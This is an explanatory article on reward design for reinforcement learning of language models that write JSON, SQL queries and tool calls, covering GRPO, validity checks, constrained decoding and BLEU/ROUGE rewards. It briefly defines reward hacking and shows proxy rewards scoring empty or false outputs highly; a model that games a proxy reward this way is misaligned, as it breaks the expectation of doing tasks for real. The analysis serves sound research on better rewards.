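# Choosing reward signals for language models that produce structured outputs

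## Structured outputs and how a reward trains a model to produce them

A structured output is text from a language model that follows a fixed format so that a program can read it without a person in between. As *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes it, a schema (a list of the permitted fields and their types) sets the format in advance, and other software then parses and uses the result. Schema-constrained output is now a standard feature of the major model providers' APIs, according to *Less Is More* (2026).

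Suppose a small business wants a model to handle its receipts. A record in JSON, a text format made of named fields, might be:

`{"vendor": "Corner Cafe", "date": "2026-03-02", "total": 4.98}`

A query in SQL, the usual language for asking questions of a database, might be:

`SELECT SUM(total) FROM receipts WHERE vendor = 'Corner Cafe';`

A tool call, which is a request to run some outside program, might be:

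`{"name": "send_email", "parameters": {"to": "accounts", "subject": "March receipts"}}`

A program can check the form of all of these at once. If the schema requires a number and the model puts the price in quotation marks, a validator flags the record. But checking the form doesn't show whether the café charged 4.98 or 49.80.

The task specification covers that second matter. It describes what the output is meant to achieve, including requirements no automatic check captures. For example, the total has to match the paper receipt, the query has to answer the question the accountant had in mind, and the email has to reach the right person, once. People rarely write down the full specification. Training data more often supplies a reference, an output the developers take as correct for a given prompt. A reference shows one way to meet the specification, and there are usually others (many different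 SQL queries return the same rows).

A small example makes the gap visible. A model reads a sentence about health and must write the fact in it as a triple of head, relation and tail. The reference is (smoking; causes; cancer). The model produces one of these:

- Output A: (cancer; causes; smoking)
- Output B: (cigarettes; causes; tumours)
- Output C: (smoking; causes; cancer)(smoking; causes; cancer)

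A person would reject A as false because it reverses cause and effect. They would accept B for most purposes, though it might be too imprecise for a strict medical database, since not every tumour is a cancer. C is true but clumsy, and they would keep the fact and strike out the repeat. A later program that stores distinct facts will also drop the repeat, but one that counts facts will get the wrong number. In *Reward Engineering for Generating Semi-structured Explanation*, Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2023) found such repeats among the errors of a model they had trained to write explanations as triples.

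### From copying a reference to earning a reward

The simplest way to use a reference is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability that the model reproduces the reference token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). This favours the exact wording of the reference and gives no credit to B. In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, writes its own outputs. A procedure assigns each output a number, the reward, and training makes outputs with higher rewards more probable. The procedure may use a reference, but the policy doesn't need access to one.

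Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) gave an early formal account of this situation in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*. Their learner proposes one translation and receives a score for it, but doesn't see the correct translation or the scores that other translations would have received. They simulated this feedback by scoring outputs on word overlap with references hidden from the learner, and used the scores to adapt a system built on parliamentary proceedings to news commentary. The system's test score on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, rose from 0.258 to 0.271, closing a little under half of the gap to the 0.285 scored by a system with full information from the news domain.

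A task specification doesn't include a way to measure how well an output meets it, so developers use a proxy, a measurable reward that stands in for the true goal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses separate notation for the ground-truth reward, which is unknown, and the proxy, which developers maximise in training in the hope that the ground-truth reward will rise too. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy rises while the true quality stalls or falls.

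The proxies for structured outputs fall into a few families:

- A validity reward gives credit for output that parses and fits its schema, whatever its content.
- A lexical reward measures the words or characters that the output shares with a reference.
- A semantic similarity reward uses a neural network to measure closeness of meaning to a reference or source.
- A field-matching reward comes from parsing the output and comparing its parts with those of the reference.
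- An execution reward comes from running the output and checking the result.
- A reward model predicts how good an output is, after training on people's preferences or ratings.
- A model judge is a language model with a prompt that asks it to score outputs, often against a list of criteria called a rubric.

Developers can also add rewards together. For example, *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2025) trains models to call tools using one reward for the response's format and another for agreement with the tool names and parameters of a reference call.

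### One training step with numbers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm that uses rewards to update the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems as a less resource-intensive variant of an older algorithm, PPO. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and instead samples several outputs for the same prompt, then compares each output's reward with their average.

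Take a group of four outputs with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The successful output lies 0.75 above it and the others lie 0.25 below, so the squared deviations average 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.433. The advantage of an output is its distance from the mean in units of the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

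The successful output therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each of the other three has an advantage of about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the successful output and lowers it for every token in the others, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability much beyond a set range around its old value in one update. The policy then samples new outputs and the cycle repeats.

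Implementations compute advantages differently. The standard deviation of 0.433 comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by four, the number of outputs, as Qian and colleagues do. Dividing by three, as statisticians often do, would give a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) uses a variant called Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are 0.75 and −0.25.

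The advantage is relative to the group, so rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 produce the same 1.73 and −0.58 as before. GRPO therefore makes the best output in a group more probable even when all the outputs are bad. The advantage also applies to the whole output, so if a record with ten fields fails because of one wrong date, the update makes the tokens of the nine correct fields less probable too.

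The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model. It subtracts beta times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training objective, where the divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have drifted from the starting model's. A larger beta keeps the policy closer to the starting model, which limits the damage from a faulty reward but also limits what the policy can learn from a good one. Settings vary a good deal. *DeepSeekMath* used a beta of 0.04 with 64 outputs per question, Han and colleagues settled on 0.3 with PPO, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leaves the penalty out to encourage exploration.

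### When the whole group scores the same

If all four outputs score 1, or all four score 0, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations set the advantages to zero in this case. Adding a small constant to the denominator has the same effect. Either way, the policy learns nothing from the rewards for that prompt.

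When every attempt at a problem earns the same reward, the KL penalty, if there is one, still applies. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates this effect using 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved in either all of 512 attempts or none. In training on these problems, the advantage signal vanished and the penalty dominated the updates, which mainly kept the policy from drifting.

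Such zero-variance groups are common. If a policy succeeds on a prompt with probability p, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then all n independent outputs in a group receive the same reward with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 90%, this happens in about 66% of groups of four and 43% of groups of eight. At a success rate of 1%, it happens in 96% of groups of four.

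In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models to make tool calls and found that up to 80% of prompts gave no gradient signal, even though they had already filtered one of the two datasets to remove prompts that were much too easy or too hard. Filtering once, before training, is unreliable because the useful prompts change as the policy improves. However, for most of training, if every output for a prompt was correct in one pass through the data, the chance that every output would be correct in the next pass was above 80% for single-turn tasks and above 90% for multi-turn tasks. Liu and colleagues therefore skip such prompts for a pass or two, which saves time without hurting final performance.

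*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists other remedies for uniform groups, in which every output gets the same reward. Some methods detect these groups and sample replacements, some predict which prompts to skip, and some construct an advantage from something other than the reward, such as the policy's uncertainty at each token. *Reasoning Curriculum* keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect output. Skipping and filtering save computation, but they don't help the policy learn from a prompt on which it always fails. A reward with partial credit can help with such prompts. For example, four tool calls may all fail an exact comparison with the reference but differ in how many parameters they get right, and partial credit would give them different scores.

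### How a reward can fail

An error may leave the score unchanged. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) shows this in a small evaluation of five models on 14 tasks. Constrained decoding blocks any token that would break the schema, and all five models produced valid output every time they used it. One task called for a web search followed by an email. The smallest model wrote only the search call, but its output was valid because the schema required at least one call. A larger model made both calls, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still got full marks from a check that counted whether the required parameters were present.

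A reward may also rank outputs wrongly, for example by scoring the reversed triple A above the paraphrase B. In GRPO this does more harm than a tie, because the update pushes probability towards the worse output. The selection error is the probability that a reward scores the worse of two outputs higher. Razin and colleagues use the complementary measure, accuracy, which is the share of output pairs that a reward model ranks in the same order as the ground truth.

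Accuracy depends on whether a reward model ranks outputs correctly, not on how far apart it scores them. A reward model that scores a good output 0.501 and a bad one 0.500 is as accurate as one that scores them 1 and 0. An accurate reward model can therefore still fail by giving every output nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to gain a fixed amount of reward grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum time tenfold. In a simplified setting, they also show that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that gets almost every pair wrong. These results may not carry over directly to GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so enlarges small differences within a group, including those that are only noise. Their experiments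 nonetheless support the same conclusions for policies trained with GRPO.

The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one language model's typical outputs and nearly equal scores to another's, so fully judging a reward requires the model it will train. Chavan's models illustrate this with a much simpler reward, schema validity. Without constrained decoding, some of their outputs broke the schema, so a validity reward could have separated valid outputs from invalid ones. With constrained decoding, every output would score 1 and every advantage would be zero, even if some outputs were missing the email.

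The choice among families of reward thus depends on how well each fits the task. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) call it unclear which type of feedback, or which combination, is best for learning human goals. Citing that survey, Han and colleagues write that one must identify sources of feedback that align well with the underlying task specification. Their own results illustrate the difficulty, since a reward that took the structure of their explanation graphs into account trained a worse model than one based on similarity of meaning. It is also hard to check the fit in advance. Casper and colleagues point out that developers mostly use a learned reward when they have no direct measure of the true goal, so they usually judge the reward by training a policy on it and inspecting the results, which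 is expensive and noisy.

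## Rewarding output that parses and fits its schema

A validity reward needs no reference, human rater or second model. A short program computes it from the output and the schema alone. Suppose the receipt model answers with a line of explanation followed by a JSON record. The program scores the response in four steps:

1. It extracts the record, usually by taking the text between agreed markers such as answer tags. If the markers are missing, the reward is zero.
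2. It parses the record, which turns the text into named fields and values. A missing bracket or a stray quotation mark makes this step fail.
3. It validates the fields against the schema. Every required key must be present, every value must have the right type, and a restricted field must hold one of its allowed values. The same rules apply inside nested objects and lists.
4. It converts the result into a number.

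Models fail at different steps. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, tested four models on demanding schemas. They found that 36% of outputs from the small model MiniCPM-3 4B didn't parse. GPT-4o's outputs parsed 92% of the time, but only 65% of them were correct, so most of its failures came at validation.

The three outputs about smoking and cancer all pass this check. In JSON, each would be a list of objects with a head, a relation and a tail, and a reasonable schema would require text in all three fields and a relation from a fixed list. A developer could reject C, the repeated triple, by adding a rule that list items must be unique. But no general rule of this kind rejects A, the reversed triple, because "cancer" is a valid head in other facts, such as (cancer; causes; fatigue).

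If a GRPO group contains only these three outputs, every advantage is zero. If the group also contains a fourth output that lacks its closing bracket, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the first three outputs each have an advantage of 0.58 and the broken one has −1.73. The policy learns to close its brackets, but the same update also makes the false triple more probable, giving it the same weight as the true ones.

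### All-or-nothing and graded scores

An all-or-nothing score gives 1 to an output that passes every step and 0 to any other. This matches how software uses the output, since a program can't load a record that almost parses. But if the schema is difficult, a policy may fail on every attempt and learn nothing.

A graded score separates outputs that nearly match the schema from those that are far off. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) gives a full bonus when the output's keys match the expected ones exactly. Otherwise, it gives partial credit equal or proportional to the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of keys found in both sets divided by the number found in either. If the schema expects `vendor`, `date` and `total` and the model writes `vendor`, `date` and `amount`, the sets share two of four keys, so the similarity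 is 0.5.

Lu and colleagues' validator scores an output by the proportion of its tokens that are correct. If the output doesn't parse, the validator splits it at the error, pads the break and continues checking the rest. Because the score is a proportion, an error lowers it less in a longer output. One bad token takes 5% off the score of a 20-token record but only 0.5% off that of a 200-token record.

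They compared the two kinds of score on a LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters, which initially got 28.51% of their test schemas right. After training on 10,000 samples, it reached 31.15% with the all-or-nothing score and 35.59% with the graded one. Changing the output format helped more than switching to the graded score. The model reached 44.89% when it wrote planning comments, which the validator ignored, inside the JSON.

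### What training on validity improves

For their main experiment, Lu and colleagues gathered more than 108,000 schema files from public collections and kept about 40,700, setting aside 3,746 for testing. Many of the schemas are long and deeply nested. About a quarter of the tasks ask for any record that fits the schema, so the content can be meaningless. One output they show as correct describes a computing notebook whose only cell is the word "north".

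The other tasks also require particular content in some fields. A field's description might ask in plain words for the base64 encoding (data written as ordinary characters) of a given phrase, while the validator's copy of the schema contains the exact expected string. A validity reward can therefore check content if the developers know the right value in advance and write it into the schema. For most extraction tasks, they don't know the value in advance and would need a reference answer for every prompt.

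The training method, Schema Reinforcement Learning, combines the validator's signal with that of a reward model that also learns during the run, so the results reflect both signals together. On the complex schemas, the method raised an 8B LLaMA model's share of valid outputs from 64.26% to 90.48%, compared with 84.47% for GPT-4o. Supervised fine-tuning raised the same model's share to 74.56%, and the paper describes the 15.92-point difference between the two methods as a gain of "up to 16%". Supervised fine-tuning was probably limited by its data, since neither automatic generators nor prompted models had produced enough conforming examples for complex schemas. The validator's main advantage here is that it doesn't need such examples.

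The effect on tool calling was mixed, which suggests that better JSON doesn't reliably make a model better at choosing tools. Lu and colleagues used the live portion of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, and required the calls in their own JSON format. The 8B model scored 24.08% before training, 52.69% after supervised fine-tuning and 70.10% after reinforcement learning. The two trained versions tied at 72.09% on simple calls. Most of the difference between them came from requests that none of the available tools could serve, where the supervised model was right 25.49% of the time and the reinforcement-learning model 65.71%. The 3B model did better with supervised fine-tuning, scoring 64.10% compared with 57.00% after reinforcement learning.

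An ablation, which removes one part of a system at a time, shows more directly what a validity reward changes. In *RL-Struct*, Hu and Wu (2025) trained a 4B Qwen model to write recipes as JSON. They misname GRPO as "Gradient Regularized Policy Optimization" but give the usual formula. Their reward sums five terms, including terms for parsing as JSON, containing all required keys and sharing words with the reference.

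Removing the parsing term from the five-term reward cut the share of outputs that parsed from 92.1% to 68.3%. Removing the required-keys term left parsing almost unchanged at 90.5%, but structural accuracy, a measure of whether the expected structure is present, fell from 89.7% to 45.6%. Each term mainly improved what it measured. Content accuracy stayed between 83.0% and 85.0%, and was slightly higher without the required-keys term than with it. The details call for some caution because the paper reports a PPO baseline trained with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, and later lists the same baseline as missing. However, the pattern is clear enough that modest errors in the numbers would not change it.

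A reward can also be called a schema adherence reward without checking the output against a schema. In *Think Inside the JSON*, Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025) trained a 1.5B model called ThinkJSON to turn manufacturing records into JSON. Their main reward is zero if the answer doesn't parse. Otherwise, it is the average of two numbers: the share of fields that match the reference, and the ratio of the shorter record's length to the longer one's. A record of the right length with every value wrong would score 0.5. A second reward checks only that the response uses the right tags. The finished model matched 62.41% of fields on average, compared with 41.43% for the far larger DeepSeek R1. However, it had also gone through supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 worked examples, and Agarwal and colleagues report no result without that stage, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the reward.

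### When good examples are available

*SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same data and found that supervised fine-tuning worked better. The benchmark contains about 1,800 images, such as menus and charts, each with its own JSON schema and a user's request. The model has to read the image and fill in the schema. The strongest model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fitted the schema 97.74% of the time but got the whole record right only 18.91% of the time, even with lenient matching.

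Their training reward combines validity with content:

$$R = \begin{cases} -0.1 & \text{if the output is not valid JSON} \\ \alpha F^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here F is the share of the reference's fields that the output matches, and α is 1.0 if the output fits the schema and 0.8 if it doesn't. A record that fits the schema and has 80% of its fields right earns 0.64. One that breaks the schema but has 90% right earns 0.648, so a modest gain in accuracy outweighs a schema violation. A valid record with nothing right earns zero, only 0.1 more than text that doesn't parse. Because F is squared, the same gain in accuracy adds more reward when accuracy is already high. Going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17, while going from 40% to 50% adds 0.09.

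Feng and colleagues trained a 3B model with this reward on 14,000 examples, using an algorithm called Mirror Descent Policy Optimization in place of GRPO. They also trained supervised versions on the same 14,000 examples and on a separate 50,000. The results, in percent and with lenient matching of values, were:

| Training | Fits the schema | Fields correct | Whole record correct |
|---|---|---|---|
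| None (baseline) | 58.7 | 45.6 | 4.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 14,000 | 72.0 | 47.1 | 4.9 |
| Supervised, 14,000 | 81.3 | 54.9 | 6.5 |
| Supervised, 50,000 | 85.8 | 56.5 | 7.1 |
| Supervised, 50,000, then reinforcement learning | 86.6 | 56.9 | 6.9 |

Reinforcement learning raised schema validity by 13.3 points but field accuracy by only 1.5, even though most of the reward depends on the fields. Supervised training on the same examples raised schema validity by 22.6 points and field accuracy by 9.3. After the larger supervised run, reinforcement learning added less than a point to either measure, and the share of fully correct records fell slightly.

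Feng and colleagues suggest that the small model had reached the limit of what it could learn from its own attempts, whereas the supervised examples came from frontier models. This would explain why form improved more than content. A reward can favour attempts that fit the schema if the model sometimes produces them, but if the model misreads a blurred price every time, there is no correct attempt to favour. The experiment covers only one model and one reward, but it is consistent with the opposite result from Schema Reinforcement Learning, where good examples were scarce and any content that fitted the schema was acceptable outside the fields with special instructions.

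### When the decoder guarantees the syntax

Constrained decoding gives valid output without any training. At each step, the decoder sets the probability of tokens that would break the schema to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one. Suppose that after `"total":` the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a quotation mark, 0.3 to the digit 4 and 0.1 to the digit 9. The schema requires a number, so the decoder removes the quotation mark, and the probabilities of the digits rise to 0.75 and 0.25.

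The constraint can correct content as well as form. On a receipt task, two of Chavan's small models had written prices as text, and the constraint raised their content score from 0 to 1. But the mask doesn't change the relative probabilities of the permitted tokens, so if the 9 was the most likely of them before masking, it still is afterwards.

Researchers disagree about whether such masks also do harm. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that they can't lower expected accuracy under certain conditions. Let Z be the total probability of the permitted tokens at a step, which is 0.4 in the receipt example. The probability of a correct answer Y* under the constraint is then

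$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \ge P(Y^*)$$

because no Z is greater than 1. The proof assumes that the correct answer fits the constraint and that the prompt, the expected format and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. It also counts an answer as wrong if a program can't extract it.

The case against masks uses the same formula. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) argues that masks distort the output most where the model puts little probability on valid continuations. Suppose a correct record has a probability of 0.30 and its Z values multiply to 0.9, while a wrong record has a probability of 0.10 and its Z values multiply to 0.2. With the mask, the probability of the correct record rises to 0.33 and that of the wrong record to 0.50. The correct record has become more likely, consistent with the proof, but it is now less likely than the wrong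 one.

The remedy in *The Hidden Cost* is to have the model write an unconstrained draft, then produce the constrained answer with that draft in its context. For a 1B model on grade-school math problems, this raised the share of answers that were both valid and correct from 15.24% to 39.0%. The gain may come from a better match between the model and the constraint, or simply from reasoning before answering.

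Nguyen and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by holding the prompt and format fixed while adding the mask, which helped. In one comparison, where models reasoned freely and then put the answer into JSON, a mask that enforced the format and expected length of the answer raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Models often did worse, however, when they had to reason inside a JSON field than when they reasoned freely. Together, these results suggest that the requested format caused most of the drop in performance that earlier work had blamed on masking. Their JSON had only one or two fields, though, and they name complex formats as an open question.

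Results on more complex schemas are less reassuring. Feng and colleagues compared the structured-output modes of commercial APIs with ordinary prompts that included the schema, on about 1,200 of their tasks. Field accuracy was 1.7 to 5.1 percentage points lower in the structured mode for all six models. For GPT-4o, schema validity rose from 92.36% to 99.67%, while field accuracy fell from 63.01% to 60.51%. The providers don't disclose everything that these modes change, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of masking. Masking looks safe for simple formats if the model can reason first, but for large schemas, field accuracy is worth measuring with and without it.

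If the decoder already guarantees valid syntax during training, a validity reward has no effect. If the decoder masks invalid tokens only in deployment, training with the reward could still help by moving probability towards valid continuations, so that the mask has less to correct. Hu and Wu propose this combination but do not test it.

The guarantee also doesn't cover schemas that the decoding engine can't support. When Lu and colleagues ran the engine XGrammar on their test schemas, it rejected most of them as unsupported, and only 7.65% of the outputs were correct. Their trained model reached 79.67% on the same test without a mask. Newer engines may support more of these schemas, but a validator can score outputs against any schema it can read, even one that no engine can enforce during generation.

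Speed is a weaker reason to prefer training, because the slowdown from constrained decoding varies so much between implementations. Hu and Wu found that the engine Outlines made generation about six times slower, and *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports slowdowns of 3.6 to 8.2 times on mathematics problems. In Chavan's tests, Outlines reduced generation speed by 9–13% on four of five models, and XGrammar reduced it by under 4%.

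Masks may matter more when a model samples at random, as it does during reinforcement learning. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) studies models that fill in tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right. When one of these models sampled at random instead of always taking its most probable choice, its accuracy on JSON tool calls fell from 63.9% to 22.3%. Constrained decoding recovered most of the loss. A policy that looks reliable in deployment may therefore produce many invalid outputs in training, which a validity reward could penalize.

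Validity can also gate other rewards. In *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026), the reward is zero unless the output decodes and contains some main content. Outputs that pass receive a content score multiplied by a form score, which includes a penalty for repetition. A gate like this would still pass the reversed triple A, but the repetition penalty could lower the score of C.

### When the policy already passes

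Simple JSON tests are now of little use for judging a reward. Monsefi, Culver and colleagues (2026) report in *DACA-GRPO* that an 8B diffusion model's output fits the schemas of json-mode-eval, a common test, 88–96% of the time before any reinforcement learning and nearly 100% afterwards. They attribute these high rates to the test's shallow schemas. Lu and colleagues measured an average depth of 4.1 levels in that test, compared with about 17 in their own.

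Prompts this easy also make poor training material. Monsefi and colleagues sample six outputs per prompt. If every prompt had a success rate of 96%, all six outputs would pass in 78% of groups, and an all-or-nothing validity reward would provide no training signal from those groups. They therefore built a harder test from real schemas on GitHub. The untrained model's outputs fit 60.55% of these schemas, and the best of three existing reinforcement learning methods raised this to 72.57%. Their own changes to the training algorithm raised it to about 85% with the same reward, so progress on hard schemas depends on the algorithm as well as the reward.

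A developer can also drop the validity reward once it stops helping. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use a JSON schema check as one of six auxiliary rewards in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*. They activate one auxiliary reward at a time, alongside the main reward for correct answers, and regularly test the policy on separate development data. When the best score stops improving by a set amount, they retire the active auxiliary reward, return the model to its best checkpoint and switch to the next auxiliary reward. The whole stage raised an 8B model's average score on a Chinese legal benchmark from 0.7667 to 0.7786. This small gain came from all seven rewards together, so the schema check probably contributed little to legal accuracy.

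## Rewarding words shared with a reference

Counting the words that an output shares with a reference takes less compute than any other way to reward content as well as form. This lexical reward needs no parser, so it works on a JSON record, a SQL query or a paragraph, and it usually gives the outputs in a group different scores. But it treats every output as a string of words, and much of the meaning of a structured output is not in the words.

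### BLEU, ROUGE and string matching

BLEU began as a quick way to compare translation systems. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2001), in *Bleu*, count the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that a machine translation shares with one or more human translations. Their basic quantity is precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Plain precision is easy to exploit. The output "the the the the the the the" scores 7 out of 7 against "The cat is on the mat", since every word in it occurs in the reference. Papineni and colleagues therefore clip the counts, so that a word earns credit only as many times as it occurs in a single reference. Here "the" earns credit twice and the precision falls to 2/7. For n-grams g in general:

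$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min(\text{count of } g \text{ in output},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in reference})}{\sum_g \text{count of } g \text{ in output}}$$

With several references, the count for each n-gram is the highest in any one of them. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the precisions for n from 1 to N, usually with N = 4, and multiplies it by a brevity penalty BP:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_n\right), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

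Here c is the output's length and r is the reference's length. The penalty is needed because a two-word output such as "of the" could have perfect precision. An output two-thirds as long as the reference loses 39% of its score. Long outputs need no separate penalty because surplus words already lower precision.

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets. They add up the counts over all sentences before dividing, and they note that the geometric mean is zero when any of the precisions is zero, which they expect to be very rare in a large enough set. They also apply the brevity penalty to the whole set, because doing so sentence by sentence would penalize short sentences too heavily. A reward has to score one output at a time, so both problems arise. For example, a triple of three words doesn't contain a run of four. Implementations usually use smoothing, which adjusts the counts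 so that no precision is zero.

ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced for summaries in *ROUGE* (2004), puts more weight on recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains. Current implementations often combine precision P and recall R into an F1 score, as *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) does for single words (ROUGE-1) and word pairs (ROUGE-2):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

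ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. P is its length divided by the length of the output, and R is its length divided by the length of the reference. Some rewards combine the two families, such as the weighted sum of BLEU and ROUGE-L that *RVLF* (2025) uses for sign language translation.

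Other lexical rewards are simpler. *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and Fauqueur, 2025) uses string matching, which finds the longest unbroken run of characters that two queries share, then divides the number of matching characters, counted in both queries, by the queries' combined length. Some SQL rewards also include a minor term for n-gram Jaccard similarity, which compares the two texts' sets of distinct n-grams in the same way as sets of schema keys.

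### Scoring the triple

The reference is still (smoking; causes; cancer). The scores in the table use only the words in each output, without punctuation. BLEU counts only single words and word pairs because the reference has only three words. The smoothed version adds one to the numerator and denominator of each precision.

| Score | A: cancer causes smoking | B: cigarettes causes tumours | C: the correct triple twice |
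|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word precision | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Word-pair precision | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| BLEU, not smoothed | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| BLEU, smoothed | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| ROUGE-1 (F1) | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Single-word Jaccard | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| String matching | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.66 |

None of these scores ranks the paraphrase B above the false triple A. Single-word overlap ranks A far higher, because A contains all three of the reference's words and B contains only one. Word-pair overlap penalizes the reversal in A with a score of zero, but it also gives B zero, because neither contains any of the reference's two word pairs.

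In a GRPO group of these three outputs, unsmoothed BLEU gives C an advantage of 1.41 and the other two −0.71 each, so the policy learns to state the fact twice, as C does. Smoothing makes this worse, because the advantages become 0.98 for A, −1.37 for B and 0.39 for C, which reinforces A, the only false output, the most.

An exact copy of the reference would score 1 on every row. If the policy already writes the reference's wording some of the time, any of these rewards can reinforce that wording. The ranking errors occur among near misses, which may be all that a group contains early in training.

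### Order, synonyms and equivalent expressions

How much order matters depends on the format. Swapping the head and tail of a triple reverses its meaning, but a reward based on single words doesn't detect the change. Moving `total` to the front of a receipt record changes nothing, because a program looks up JSON fields by name, yet a reward based on longer n-grams penalises it. A developer can avoid this penalty by putting the keys into a standard order before scoring, but that doesn't help single-word rewards detect swapped triples.

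Adding more references partly solves the problem of synonyms. If the developers added (cigarettes; causes; tumours) as a second reference, B would score 1. But they can't list every acceptable wording, and A would keep its perfect single-word score. Graph-BLEU and Graph-ROUGE, which apply these counts to each triple in a graph, still depend on the choice of words.

Equivalent expressions are a particular problem in code. Take the query that adds up the café's receipts, followed by two attempts at it:

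- Reference: `SELECT SUM(total) FROM receipts WHERE vendor = 'Corner Cafe';`
- First attempt: `SELECT MAX(total) FROM receipts WHERE vendor = 'Corner Cafe';`
- Second attempt: `SELECT SUM(r.total) FROM receipts AS r WHERE r.vendor = 'Corner Cafe';`

The first attempt is wrong because it returns the largest receipt instead of the sum. The second only gives the table a short name, and it always returns the right answer. Splitting the queries at spaces gives the wrong one a single-word precision of 8/9 (0.89) and the right one 7/11 (0.64).

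These scores also give every word the same weight. Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric* points out that dropping the word "a" lowers the score as much as replacing NASA with ESA, and that dropping "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. The problem is worse for structured outputs because much of their text is fixed. The receipt record splits at spaces into seven pieces, three of which are field names. Writing 49.80 for 4.98 lowers the precision only to 0.86, and a record with every value wrong still scores 0.43.

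### The evidence for BLEU as a reward

*TensorBLEU* (2025) credits Ranzato and colleagues (2015) with introducing training on such scores, using REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm. They wanted to fix a mismatch in supervised training, where a model continues only correct text but later has to continue its own mistakes. Sokolov and colleagues' translation experiments followed a year later. Researchers then ran into unstable training and degraded output, according to *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025). *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) used the mean of three ROUGE scores to train a small model to write critiques that helped GPT-3 revise its plans and summaries. For sorting lists of words alphabetically, it used a reward based on edit distance, the number of words to insert, delete or replace. The critiques raised the share of correctly sorted lists from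 63.7% to 66.1%, but simply telling GPT-3 to improve its answer gave 65.9%.

Chang and colleagues revived the idea with GRPO and stronger models. They first measured how often the answer with the higher BLEU score was the one people preferred, using about 900 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers to their own prompt. The data has no reference answers, so they used ones written by other language models. Always choosing the longer answer matched users' preferences 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

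With one reference, agreement depended heavily on which model had written it. References from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9%, worse than choosing by length, while those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave just over 72%. Agreement rose as Chang and colleagues added references, reaching 74.2% with five. Part of that rise may come from better references rather than more of them, because the initial pair didn't include Claude's, which were added only in the set of four.

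They compared these figures with two reward models. The smaller, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with users 76.7% of the time. The larger, with 27 billion, agreed 75.6% of the time according to the paper's introduction and 77.6% according to its results section. The second figure is probably right, because it appears with the results for the smaller model and the length baseline, but nothing in the paper confirms this. Either way, BLEU with five references came within 3.4 points of a scorer that needs much more compute.

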